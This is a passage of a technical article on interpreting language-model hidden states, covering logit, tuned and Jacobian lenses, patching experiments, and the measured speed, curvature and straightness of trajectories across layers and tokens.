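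Measurements on Pythia 6.9B support the argument. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its absolute value never exceeded 0.05, but for random vectors of the same dimension it rarely exceeded 0.0006. Belrose and colleagues also removed each of the 32 layers in turn. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely affected the predictions.

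These cosines limit how much of the trajectory the idea can explain. A cosine of −0.05 means 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest moves the hidden state without changing this loss to first order, although it may affect later layers or other positions.

"Iterative" also has a weaker meaning here than in dynamical systems, because the layers don't share weights. A layer also can't compute the gradient and then follow it, since the gradient depends on a token that the model hasn't received yet.

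The Taylor argument relies only on updates that add to a running vector, so it should apply to other networks with such updates. Paulo and colleagues tested this on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent networks without ordinary attention. The tuned lens again did better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved with every layer. The lens reads the residual stream across layers, so this result supports iterative inference over depth. It does not show how the recurrent state, which these networks update by a fixed rule at each token, behaves along the text.

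### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens that they didn't train to match the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a question about cause and effect: if an intermediate hidden state changed slightly, how would the final ones change? The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th number of the intermediate one. The lens uses an average of such matrices for each layer:

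J_l = average of ∂h[L,t′] / ∂h[l,t] over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h[l,t]) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h[l,t]))

If J_l were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivative over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, because the derivative for a single text also reflects how that text happens to use a concept. In their main experiments, they took the derivative of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which gave slightly cleaner readings. This takes more compute than the logit lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each text requires one forward pass and one backward pass for each number in the hidden state, but the whole computation is done only once per model.

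The condition t′ ≥ t extends the average along the token axis, so it includes effects on later columns as well as on the same one. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs of positions, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them, or under 2%. Those same-position pairs can contribute more than their share to the reading, because the residual connection carries a change directly up its own column, while other columns receive it only through attention. Both kinds of effect are mixed in one matrix, so if the state at "dog" tends to make "paws" likelier ten words later, "paws" can rank highly at "dog" even though it is a poor guess for the next word.

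The derivative is averaged over fixed texts, so it leaves out the effect a change in one column has on later columns by making the model choose a different token.

The variant that Gurnee and colleagues call "self-only" is the right one for a claim about depth alone, because it counts only t′ = t and blocks the effect of attention between positions. Another variant counts only later positions. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the versions they compared were about equally good at finding the target concepts. Mixing effects across layers and token positions may therefore make little difference to which words appear, but it does change what a reading means.

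Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, by percentage of depth. In roughly the first third, the readings are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, the readings are concepts relevant to the text, including some that are in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 became the top reading at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

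*J-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave plausible continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, then "legs" and "claws". Its top words in the middle layers are often useful for working out the answer but aren't possible next words, so they shouldn't be read as successive estimates of the next word.

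We don't yet know why the first third is noisy. The early layers may not yet contain anything that can be expressed in words, or they may contain something the lens can't read. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, supports the second possibility. A single matrix can't reproduce the nonlinear response of many layers, and the error grows with the number of layers it replaces. But *U-Space* (2026) tried a variant designed to read early layers more cleanly and found no improvement there, although it tested only uncertainty detection.

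Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence, without using the lens, that the model itself changes at the depth where the readings become clear. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one of the two and switched abruptly. The early layers could still contain concepts in a form that the lens misses.

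The Jacobian lens may also work less well on small models. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers compared. That result alone is consistent with the results on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the output. But the post reports that it also did worse on the task where, in theory, it should do better. Using 150 texts instead of 1,000 probably doesn't explain the failure, since ten were enough for good results on Sonnet. However, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in an invited commentary on the paper.

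### When the prediction settles

The three lenses can give different readings of the same column. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" above it. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, before the Jacobian lens showed any sign of Mars.

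This is the side effect of the training objective. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens gets its advantage over the logit lens from the vector b_l, which is the same for every text, and its matrix does almost nothing. If a lens has to make the same prediction every time, its training loss is lowest when it predicts the model's average output, in which common words have the highest probabilities.

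Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and concluded that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the end. However, a lens that relied mainly on its fixed vector would also favour frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens to show that the early readings reflect the hidden states, and Gurnee and colleagues found the problem in a different model. Still, the frequent tokens in the early readings are weak evidence that the model itself makes such guesses.

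Differences between tokens are harder to explain this way. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation reach the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token takes more layers than the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found with the logit lens that output distributions converge at 61% to 90% of depth, and later for rare tokens than for common ones. The delay ranged from 0.4 layers in the smallest Pythia model to 7 in one with 1.4 billion parameters. Tuned lenses showed a similar delay, so it probably isn't an artefact of either lens. Convergence isn't always gradual. In some pattern-copying tasks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the readings stay spread over many words until the last few layers.

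Researchers often summarize a column by its prediction depth, or layer of commitment, which is the layer after which the top word no longer changes. In the toy model this is layer 3. Every column has such a layer, even if its readings keep changing until the end, so its existence doesn't show that the model made a decision there.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tested whether models commit to an answer later when they are uncertain. It covered five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, and treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones. With the tuned lens, the probability of the model's final answer rose abruptly at about the same layers whether that answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Of the 85 correlations in the paper's table, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. The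 layer of commitment is therefore a poor detector of errors. It is less clear whether it is equally poor at detecting uncertainty, because a model can be confident and wrong.

### The same lens along a row

Each word in a row of logit lens outputs is a prediction for a different position. For the input "the lazy dog", the top row gives the model's predictions, perhaps "old" at "the", "dog" at "lazy" and "sleeps" at "dog". These are candidates for positions 2, 3 and 4, whereas the words in the column at "dog" are all candidates for position 4. The model predicted "dog" after the actual word "lazy", not after its own guess "old", so the row isn't a sentence it was composing.

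Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top word of the Jacobian lens stays the same from one position to nearby ones, and compared this with shuffled positions. In the early layers, the word persisted about as often as expected by chance. It persisted much more in the middle layers, then fell back towards chance in the final layers as the readings switched to the next token. The middle layers can therefore stay on one topic across a text, while the reading at each position changes from noise to a concept to a prediction as depth increases.

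If "fruit" ranks first at ten successive positions along a row, each position may have passed the information to the next, or each may have retrieved it separately, through attention, from an instruction earlier in the prompt. A lens can't distinguish these cases, so steady readings don't establish that a state has settled. Gurnee and colleagues expect these contents to change more abruptly between tokens than human thoughts do over time, because attention can retrieve earlier states when needed.

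### What patching and ablation add

A lens shows that a word can be read from a hidden state, but this correlation doesn't establish that later layers use the word. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a word ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top words.

Readings can also contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image-processing models whether a picture contained a certain object. They used a tuned lens to follow only the top two answer tokens, in practice "yes" and "no", through the layers. From these two series of numbers, they could recover much of what the full hidden states contained about the scene, including properties the question hadn't mentioned.

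To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden state. Patching replaces all or part of it with a state from another run, and ablation removes a component. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position from a question about sentiment and copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens had all the valid options in its top ranks, so in this case patching confirmed the lens's reading.

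Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such single-concept swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

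Another of their experiments shows that a word can appear in the readings even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. They gave the model a passage in Spanish with one of several tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all of them. They then swapped it for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

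Interventions also have weaknesses. Setting a component to zero can produce a hidden state unlike any that the model normally computes, so Belrose and colleagues replaced components with their average values instead. With this method, the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens in Pythia 410M also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A failed swap is also harder to interpret than a successful one. None of Gurnee and colleagues' 48 ordinary-strength swaps of number words worked. The model may not have used those concepts, or the lens may have had the wrong directions for them. Researchers can also inject a new concept and follow it with a lens, which tests how a disturbance spreads.

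Even a reading that passes these tests covers only a small part of the layer trajectory. Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states with combinations of up to about 25 of the lens's word directions, which accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the movement from layer to layer therefore can't be read as words and has to be described with geometric measures such as speed and curvature.

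## Measuring speed and curvature across layers

The column at "dog" in the three-layer toy model passes through the points (−1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so its steps are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Even if we couldn't read these vectors as words, we could measure how far each step goes, how sharply the path turns and how directly it reaches its end.

*Step length*, or speed, is the distance between successive states. In the toy column, the step lengths are 2, 1 and 1.41. The *turning angle* θ between a step d and the next step d′ follows from

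cos θ = (d · d′) / (|d| |d′|)

At an angle of 0° the path continues straight ahead, and at 180° it goes straight back. The toy column turns by 90° and then by 45°. Papers on hidden states usually call this angle, or its average over a column, the *curvature*. The *length-to-chord ratio* is the total length of the steps divided by the straight-line distance from the first point to the last. It is 1 for a straight path and 4.41 / 2.24 = 1.97 for the toy column. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant called the line-shape score, which first rescales every step to length one. The toy column's score is 1.73.

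Papers use "curvature" for different quantities. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) define "directional curvature" in *Truth as a Trajectory* as the cosine rather than the angle, so a straight path gets the highest value. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the angle formula to successive tokens at one layer, so it measures curvature along a row of the grid.

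These measures work on any ordered list of vectors, such as a shop's monthly sales with one number per product, so using them doesn't require treating depth as time. That assumption is necessary only for claims about repeating a rule, such as the claim that the vector would settle down if the model had more layers.

### Chance is 90 degrees for steps and 120 for points

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero and typically deviates from it by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 768, that deviation is 0.036, which puts the angle about two degrees from 90°. So if every layer added a vector in a random direction, nearly all turning angles would be close to 90°.

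The same fact gives the length-to-chord ratio expected by chance. The squared length of a sum of steps is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice the dot product of every pair, and for independent steps these dot products are close to zero. A path of N independent steps of length s therefore has length Ns and ends about s√N from its start. The ratio is about √N, or 3.5 for 12 layers.

Now suppose that the points are independent instead of the steps. Draw x, y and z separately from a cloud centred on the origin, and let s² be their typical squared length. Products of different points are close to zero, so

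(y − x) · (z − y) = y·z − y·y − x·z + x·y ≈ −s²

Each step has a squared length of about 2s², so the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°. This is because any two of the points are about the same distance apart, so the three form an equilateral triangle, and walking around a 60° corner means turning by 120°. Moving the whole cloud away from the origin doesn't change the angle, because the steps are differences between points.

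| | Independent steps | Independent points |
|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | 90° | 120° |
| Length-to-chord ratio, 12 steps | 3.5 | 12 |
| Length-to-chord ratio, 32 steps | 5.7 | 32 |
| Meaning of a measured 110° | doubles back | straighter than chance |

Independent steps are the natural baseline for a column, because each state is the previous one plus an update. Successive states in a row have no such link, so independent points are the better baseline there. An angle of 110° between successive steps in a column therefore means that each step partly undoes the one before, with a backward component of about a third of its length. In a row, the same angle means that the path is straighter than a path through independent points.

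The two chance values, 120° and 90°, are the ends of one scale. If neighbouring points have correlation ρ, points two apart have correlation ρ², and so on, then the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps is −(1 − ρ)/2. The angle is 120° when ρ = 0 and 110° when ρ = 0.32, and it approaches 90° as ρ approaches 1. A row can therefore be straighter than chance because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, even if it has no tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

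### Choices that change the answer

The first choice is whether to start the path at the embedding, layer 0. Leaving it out lowers the toy column's length-to-chord ratio from 1.97 to 1.08, which makes an indirect path almost straight. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) includes the embedding. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) leaves it out and averages the tokens in each word. The straighter paths it reports at the ends of sentences are therefore paths of whole words from the first layer upwards.

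At the last layer, many models normalize the vector once more before the unembedding. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) excludes this step, while the formula that Aubry and colleagues give for the last layer includes it. If the last step of a trajectory looks unlike the others, this normalization is the first thing to check.

The chance ratio also depends on how the vectors grow. Aubry and colleagues found that vector length increases roughly exponentially with depth in trained models. If each of 32 independent steps is 20% longer than the one before, the last few steps account for most of both the path and the chord, and the chance ratio falls from 5.7 to 3.3. Comparing the path with √32 would then make it look straight, even though all the angles are still 90°. Di Sipio and colleagues avoid this problem by building random paths that keep the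 measured step lengths and change only the directions. The line-shape score avoids it by giving all steps the same length.

A column can come from one position or from an average over many. For each vocabulary entry, *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* averages the columns at the positions just before it. The average for "dog" includes the columns at "the" in "he walked the dog" and "her" in "she fed her dog". Averaging makes the layers look simpler than they are, since an affine map misses about 3% of the step in these averages but 17% in individual states.

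In the same paper, a shift common to all tokens typically accounts for 76% of the squared step length. An angle measured without subtracting this shift may depend mostly on the two layers involved and little on the text.

Lengths and angles also depend on the chosen definition of distance. *Curved Inference* (2025) measures them by their effect on the logits, so a step that leaves every logit unchanged has length zero. In the toy model, this definition changes the two turning angles from 90° and 45° to 73° and 55°.

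### Are layer trajectories straight?

Di Sipio and colleagues took a noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and followed it through 12 BERT-type models, which read text in both directions. They also generated 1,000 random paths for each word. In the 12-layer BERT model, all but 45 of the 1,100 turning angles were within 10° of 90°. But the length-to-chord ratio averaged 5.29 for the words' paths, compared with 3.42 for the random paths.

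These results are compatible because the turning angle compares only neighbouring steps, while the ratio depends on every pair of steps, so neither measure can replace the other. If all 12 steps had the same length, an average angle of 93° across the 66 pairs would produce a ratio of 5.29. A DeBERTa model of the same depth showed the reverse pattern, with 236 turns sharper than 100° but a ratio of 2.71, close to its chance value of 2.63.

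Di Sipio and colleagues interpret these bends as evidence that the vectors move through a curved space, as light does near the sun. But a path can also bend in flat space, so the bends don't show that the space is curved. The comparison with random paths shows only that the directions of successive steps aren't independent. BERT normalizes the vector after each addition, which keeps its length within bounds and may itself make the path bend.

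Their last experiment compared the path of "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday" with its path after removing either "river" or "yesterday". Across 50 such sets of sentences, removing the word that settled the meaning changed the path more than removing the other word. In this example, though, removing "river" also moves "bank" one position to the left, while removing "yesterday" doesn't. Removing "yesterday" would also be useless as a control in a causal model, where deleting a later word doesn't change the path of "bank".

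Aubry and colleagues measured 38 causal language models on 1,200 benchmark prompts. The line-shape score averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in the same architectures with random weights. The score expected by chance is 5.7 for models with 32 layers, the most common depth in the sample, and 6.9 for models with 48. Untrained models are therefore close to chance, and training makes their paths straighter. Checkpoints of Pythia 12B also showed straightness increasing during training at three depths.

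The paths are far from straight, although Aubry and colleagues call this a considerable degree of linearity. With 32 layers, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average angle of 88.6° between all pairs of steps. In 4,096 dimensions, even this small an average deviation from 90° over hundreds of pairs is clearly not due to chance. But the path is still more than four times as long as its chord when all steps are rescaled to the same length.

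The results so far depend only on the layers being in order. Aubry and colleagues' main finding comes closer to treating depth as time. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian of its update and found the directions it stretches most. These directions largely matched from layer to layer in trained models but not in untrained ones. Among models without fine-tuning, those with stronger matching tended to have higher benchmark scores. Matching explained about 72% of the variance in scores, although the models also differed in size, data and training.

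If the match were perfect and the amount of stretching constant, every layer would apply the same linear rule:

h[l+1,t] − h[l,t] = A h[l,t]

One rule repeated at every layer could produce the exponential growth in vector length, and it would make depth at least approximately a time axis. But layers can stretch vectors by different amounts along the same directions. The Jacobian also describes only small changes around one trajectory. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that layers act similarly.

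### Fitting a rule of motion

Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the path itself rather than summarize it in one number. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks, ran them through a 24-layer GPT-2 model and recorded the column at the last position of each chunk. The individual paths were scattered around a common route.

At each layer, the states form a cloud with some long and some short directions. The fitted rule rotates and stretches the cloud at one layer to match the cloud at a later one, and adds noise:

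h[l+k] = U_{l+k} Λ U_lᵀ h[l] + w

U_lᵀ expresses the state in terms of the cloud's main directions at layer l, Λ rescales each component, and U_{l+k} rotates the result into the cloud's main directions at layer l+k. The noise w is approximately Gaussian and equally large in all directions, and its variance grows by about 20% per layer.

The predicted clouds overlapped closely with the real ones. This is weak evidence about individual paths, because the rule takes the spread of the later cloud from the data, so the prediction matches that spread by construction. The rule's error on a particular chunk goes into w. Sarfati and colleagues emphasize that the model itself contains no randomness here. The rule uses only one column, but the real update also depends on earlier columns, so differences in context appear as noise.

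They also kept only the 256 most important of the 1,024 directions after each layer, which changed the output by about a tenth as much as outputs differ between unrelated texts. But these directions turn gradually with depth, so one can't discard the same 768 at every layer.

Random tokens followed a similar bundle of paths, but a linear classifier could separate them from real text at every layer. When the whole model had random weights, the paths were nearly straight and parallel, and the noise no longer fitted the formula. When only layers 13 to 24 had random weights, the paths stopped and spread out around their positions at layer 12. The straight paths in the untrained model seem to contradict the near-chance scores that Aubry and colleagues reported, possibly because Sarfati and colleagues judged the shape from plots of a few leading directions, while the line-shape score uses all directions.

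The rule has separate matrices for each layer, so it only requires the layers to be in order. Sarfati and colleagues extended it to a continuous-time equation by interpolating between layers, but say the interpolated positions have no interpretive value.

*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* tests this kind of rule more strictly. It first separates several meanings of "flow". In theoretical work, a flow is an equation that treats depth as continuous time. In experiments, it can be the measured path of one prompt through the layers. In a third usage, it is an equation fitted to hidden states along the token axis, that is, along the generated text. The paper adds a fourth meaning, the set of average paths for all vocabulary entries.

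It fits linear and quadratic rules to the steps of these average paths in two Pythia models and tests them on held-out tokens. With the states reduced to 16 dimensions, the quadratic rule predicted the steps better than the linear one at every layer of both models. In the smaller model, the quadratic rule typically explained 83% of the variation in the steps, compared with 69% for the linear rule.

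A control experiment shows that most of the quadratic rule's advantage comes from reducing a curved cloud of states to too few dimensions. The control used an artificial flow that was exactly affine in all 768 dimensions, apart from noise, and reduced it to 16 dimensions in the same way. The quadratic rule still did better, by 88% of the original margin. The better evidence of nonlinearity is the 17% that an affine map misses in individual states at the full 768 dimensions.

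The paper also tests whether layers push tokens towards denser regions of the space. If they did, each step would have a positive dot product with the direction in which density rises fastest. The dot product was positive for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when the paper paired each step with another token's density direction. The same test gave 100% in artificial flows that do move towards higher density. Part of the tokens' motion follows the slope of some other function, and the rest rotates, which matters for claims about cycles.

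One experiment did treat depth as a process, starting from a real embedding-level average and applying the twelve fitted steps in sequence. Halfway through the model, the simulated tokens had only 53% of the real spread. The simulation drew new noise at every step, but a real token's deviation from the rule persists across steps. When each simulated token kept the deviations of one real token, the spread stayed between 93% and 119% of the real value up to the last layer before normalization. The apparent noise in a single step is partly the token's identity, so the position in 16 dimensions is not a complete state.

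Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, uses only pairs of adjacent layers, not whole trajectories. For a given hidden state, Yoo finds similar states and fits a map from them to their counterparts at the next layer, without using other token positions. In Pythia, DistilGPT2 and Mamba models, the step predicted by the map pointed in almost the same direction as the real step. The remainder of the real step pointed in a different direction, often more than 60° away from the predicted step.

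Yoo then replaced the real next state with the prediction. Larger errors tended to change the output more, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. This shows that a prediction can fit most of the step and still miss something the output depends on. Speed and curvature have the same weakness, since both give most weight to the largest part of the movement. The correlations don't show that the part the prediction missed is especially important for its size, because a larger disturbance would usually change the output more anyway.

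### Correct answers and the shape of the path

Damirchi and colleagues asked whether trajectories differ between correct and incorrect answers. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on questions followed by a candidate answer and first tried simple measures, including speed, acceleration, curvature and total length. Speed best distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but no measure was consistently as accurate as the model's own answer probabilities.

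They then trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the full steps, which they call displacements. The LSTM receives every step in the first column from bottom to top, then every step in the second, and so on. This order combines both axes into one sequence, so the top of each column is followed by the bottom of the next, although no layer connects them.

The baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden states of one middle layer. The table gives average accuracy on benchmarks the classifiers were not trained on. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy are sets of school science questions.

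| What the classifier receives | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, one layer (linear probe) | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Steps at one layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Steps at all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All steps, without order | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| All steps, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |

On ARC-Easy, one column was almost as useful as the entire grid. The grid's advantage on ARC-Challenge could come from either axis or from the two combined.

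Damirchi and colleagues take the gap between the last two rows as evidence that the order of the steps matters. But removing the order also removes the information about which layer each step came from. A better test would shuffle the layers in the same way for every answer and retrain the LSTM. If accuracy stayed the same, the classifier would need the layers' identities but not their sequence, and "trajectory" would be a misleading name for what it uses.

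Using steps instead of hidden states didn't always help either. An LSTM trained on hidden states reached 83.6% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 79.3% for steps. On OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, it reached 69.9% with hidden states and 76.8% with steps.

In August 2026, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* replied that knowing how a state moves, without knowing where it is, isn't enough to determine the computation. The toy model illustrates this, because the same step has different effects from different starting states. Adding (0, 1) to the state (1, 0) changes the top word from "and" to "barks", but adding it to (0, 1) leaves "sleeps" on top.

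The paper keeps the LSTM and adds two limited descriptions of location. One replaces the answer's final state with the nearest of 128 learned reference points. The other keeps the direction of the hidden states at six layers but discards their length. With the detector trained on ARC-Challenge, these additions raised its accuracy in picking the right answer on unseen reasoning benchmarks from 63.2% to 75.2%. The gain ranged from 7 to 12 points depending on which of six benchmarks the detector was trained on, and a motion-only LSTM four times as wide still scored lower.

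The rerun also weakens the original case for motion. On Llama 3.1 8B, motion alone scored higher than a linear probe for five of the six training benchmarks, but lower for ARC-Challenge (63.2% versus 64.1%). Averaged over three training benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same on one larger model, and motion scored 2.5 points lower on another.

The complete list of steps and the text together determine every location, so "underdetermined" is too strong. In Llama, the token determines the embedding, and adding the steps to it in order gives each later state. The results support a narrower conclusion, that this LSTM classifier doesn't recover enough of that information by itself.

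Location helped most when taken from the middle of the model. Using six layers from the middle third, accuracy averaged 75.6% over all eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the early third and 69.5% for the late third. Motion alone gave 63.1%. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* describes its location readers as treating the chosen layers as an unordered set, although each layer has its own slot in the input. The largest improvement therefore came from a collection of states labelled by layer, which doesn't require time or an ordered path.

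## Measuring speed and curvature across tokens

The same formulas apply along a row, to the states at successive tokens. Suppose that in one layer of a toy model, "the", "lazy" and "dog" have the hidden states (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The steps between them are (2, 0) and (−1, 2). Their lengths are 2 and 2.24, and their dot product is −2. The cosine of the angle between the steps is −2 / (2 × 2.24) = −0.45, so the path turns by 117° at "lazy", close to the 120° that independent points would give.

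Someone who knew only the first two states could guess the third by repeating the step between them. The guess would be (2, 1) + (2, 0) = (4, 1), which is 3.6 away from the actual state. On a straight path with constant speed, the guess would be exact. According to the straightening hypothesis, training brings successive hidden states closer to a straight line, which makes the next state easier to extrapolate and the next token easier to predict.

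### From video frames to words

The hypothesis comes from vision research. A video frame is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, where even a simple movement follows a strongly curved path. In *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) recorded from groups of neurons in anaesthetized macaques while showing them frames from short clips. They compared the curvature of the responses with that of a simulated population that preserved the curvature of the pixels. For natural clips, the real responses were straighter by a median of 9.9°. For artificial clips that faded from the first frame to the last, they were more curved by 24.4°, but a fade is already perfectly straight in pixels, so it could hardly become straighter.

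The monkeys saw the frames in random order with blank screens in between, and the researchers arranged the responses in the clip's order afterwards. A shared memory of the clip therefore couldn't have made neighbouring responses similar. In a transformer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to every state, which can make neighbouring states similar.

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and averaged the turning angles in each layer. The average was about 120° in the first layer, fell to about 110° in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. Random paths of the same lengths averaged 119.99°. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change from layer to layer.

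The drop was larger in larger models, across five models with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It also grew with training data, up to 100 million tokens. A 12-layer model trained on 1 million tokens barely straightened its sentences. At 1 billion tokens the angle itself was still falling, but the first layer had also become straighter, so the drop between the layers stayed the same.

### Straighter rows, not straighter columns

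Hosseini and Fedorenko measured one angle per row and found that the row at layer 20 is straighter than the row at layer 1. The phrase "straightening through the layers" can be misread as a statement about columns, but none of their angles involves a step from one layer to the next.

Row angles do not constrain the shape of a column. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in one row leaves the steps along that row, and therefore the angles between them, unchanged, but it shifts the point each column passes through at that layer. A suitable choice of vector for each layer could give the column at "dog" any shape without changing any row angle. Real layers do add large shared vectors, as the averaged Pythia trajectories showed.

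### What a drop of ten degrees can do

If two successive steps have the same length s and the angle between them is θ, predicting the next state by repeating the first step gives an error of s√(2 − 2 cos θ). The error is 1.73s at 120° and 1.64s at 110°, while predicting no movement gives an error of s. Repeating the first step is more accurate than predicting no movement only when θ is below 60°, so it predicts the full hidden state poorly even in the straightest layers of GPT-2 XL.

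The angle is computed over all 1,600 dimensions, so a small part of the state may still follow a much straighter path. *Priors in Time* (2025) separates each token's representation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new, and finds that the predictable part forms smooth paths. Some smoothness is expected because the predictable part is computed from the preceding text, most of which stays the same from one token to the next. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) assumes that token trajectories are "locally linear almost everywhere" once an error term is removed, and turns this assumption into a training loss. Both papers describe a component of the hidden state, so an average angle of 110° for the whole state neither confirms nor refutes them.

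A simpler explanation for the drop is that hidden states change slowly, so neighbouring ones are similar. A correlation of 0.32 between neighbours is enough to produce 110°. In *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated random paths and confirmed that slower change lowers the average angle, whatever the number of dimensions.

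Hosseini and Fedorenko mention the possibility that predicting language favours slowly changing information about context, with straighter paths as a side effect. Two of their supplementary results fit this explanation well. Disabling attention in early layers reduced the straightening more than disabling other components did, and attention is the component that gives neighbouring states a shared context. BERT's paths across tokens also became straighter in its later layers, although BERT learns to fill in missing words using the context on both sides rather than to predict the next word.

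Xu and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse. They measured how slowly brain signals changed in two people listening to a story, found slower change in higher language areas, and inferred that the paths there are straighter. Their result can't help decide between the two explanations because it assumes that slower change means a straighter path. Reporting the correlation ρ between neighbouring states alongside the angle would be more informative. If the cosine of the angle is close to −(1 − ρ)/2, slow change is enough to explain it. An average angle below 90° would be evidence of real persistence in direction.

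### Straightness and predictability

Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about layer 7 onwards, the trajectories of the generated sentences were straighter than those of the human originals. The researchers call this experiment perhaps the most direct test of the hypothesis and conclude that the model tends towards straight trajectories.

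But a model computes the same hidden states when it re-reads a text as when it generates it, so the row of states doesn't depend on who wrote the text. The experiment therefore compares two sets of sentences. In the paper's example, a person continued "He is a" with "young pup and will learn over", and the model continued it with "very good player, he is a", which repeats the opening words. Common words and repeated phrases might make a row straighter regardless of who wrote them. Comparing the model's sentences with equally predictable human ones would help settle this.

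Predictability is weakly related to curvature. Sentences with rarer three-word sequences had slightly more curved rows in the middle layers of the trained model, but not in the untrained one. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* repeats this analysis for single tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. It compares the average of the last three angles with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The correlation was highest in the straightest layers, but reached only about 0.15, which corresponds to 2% of the variance.

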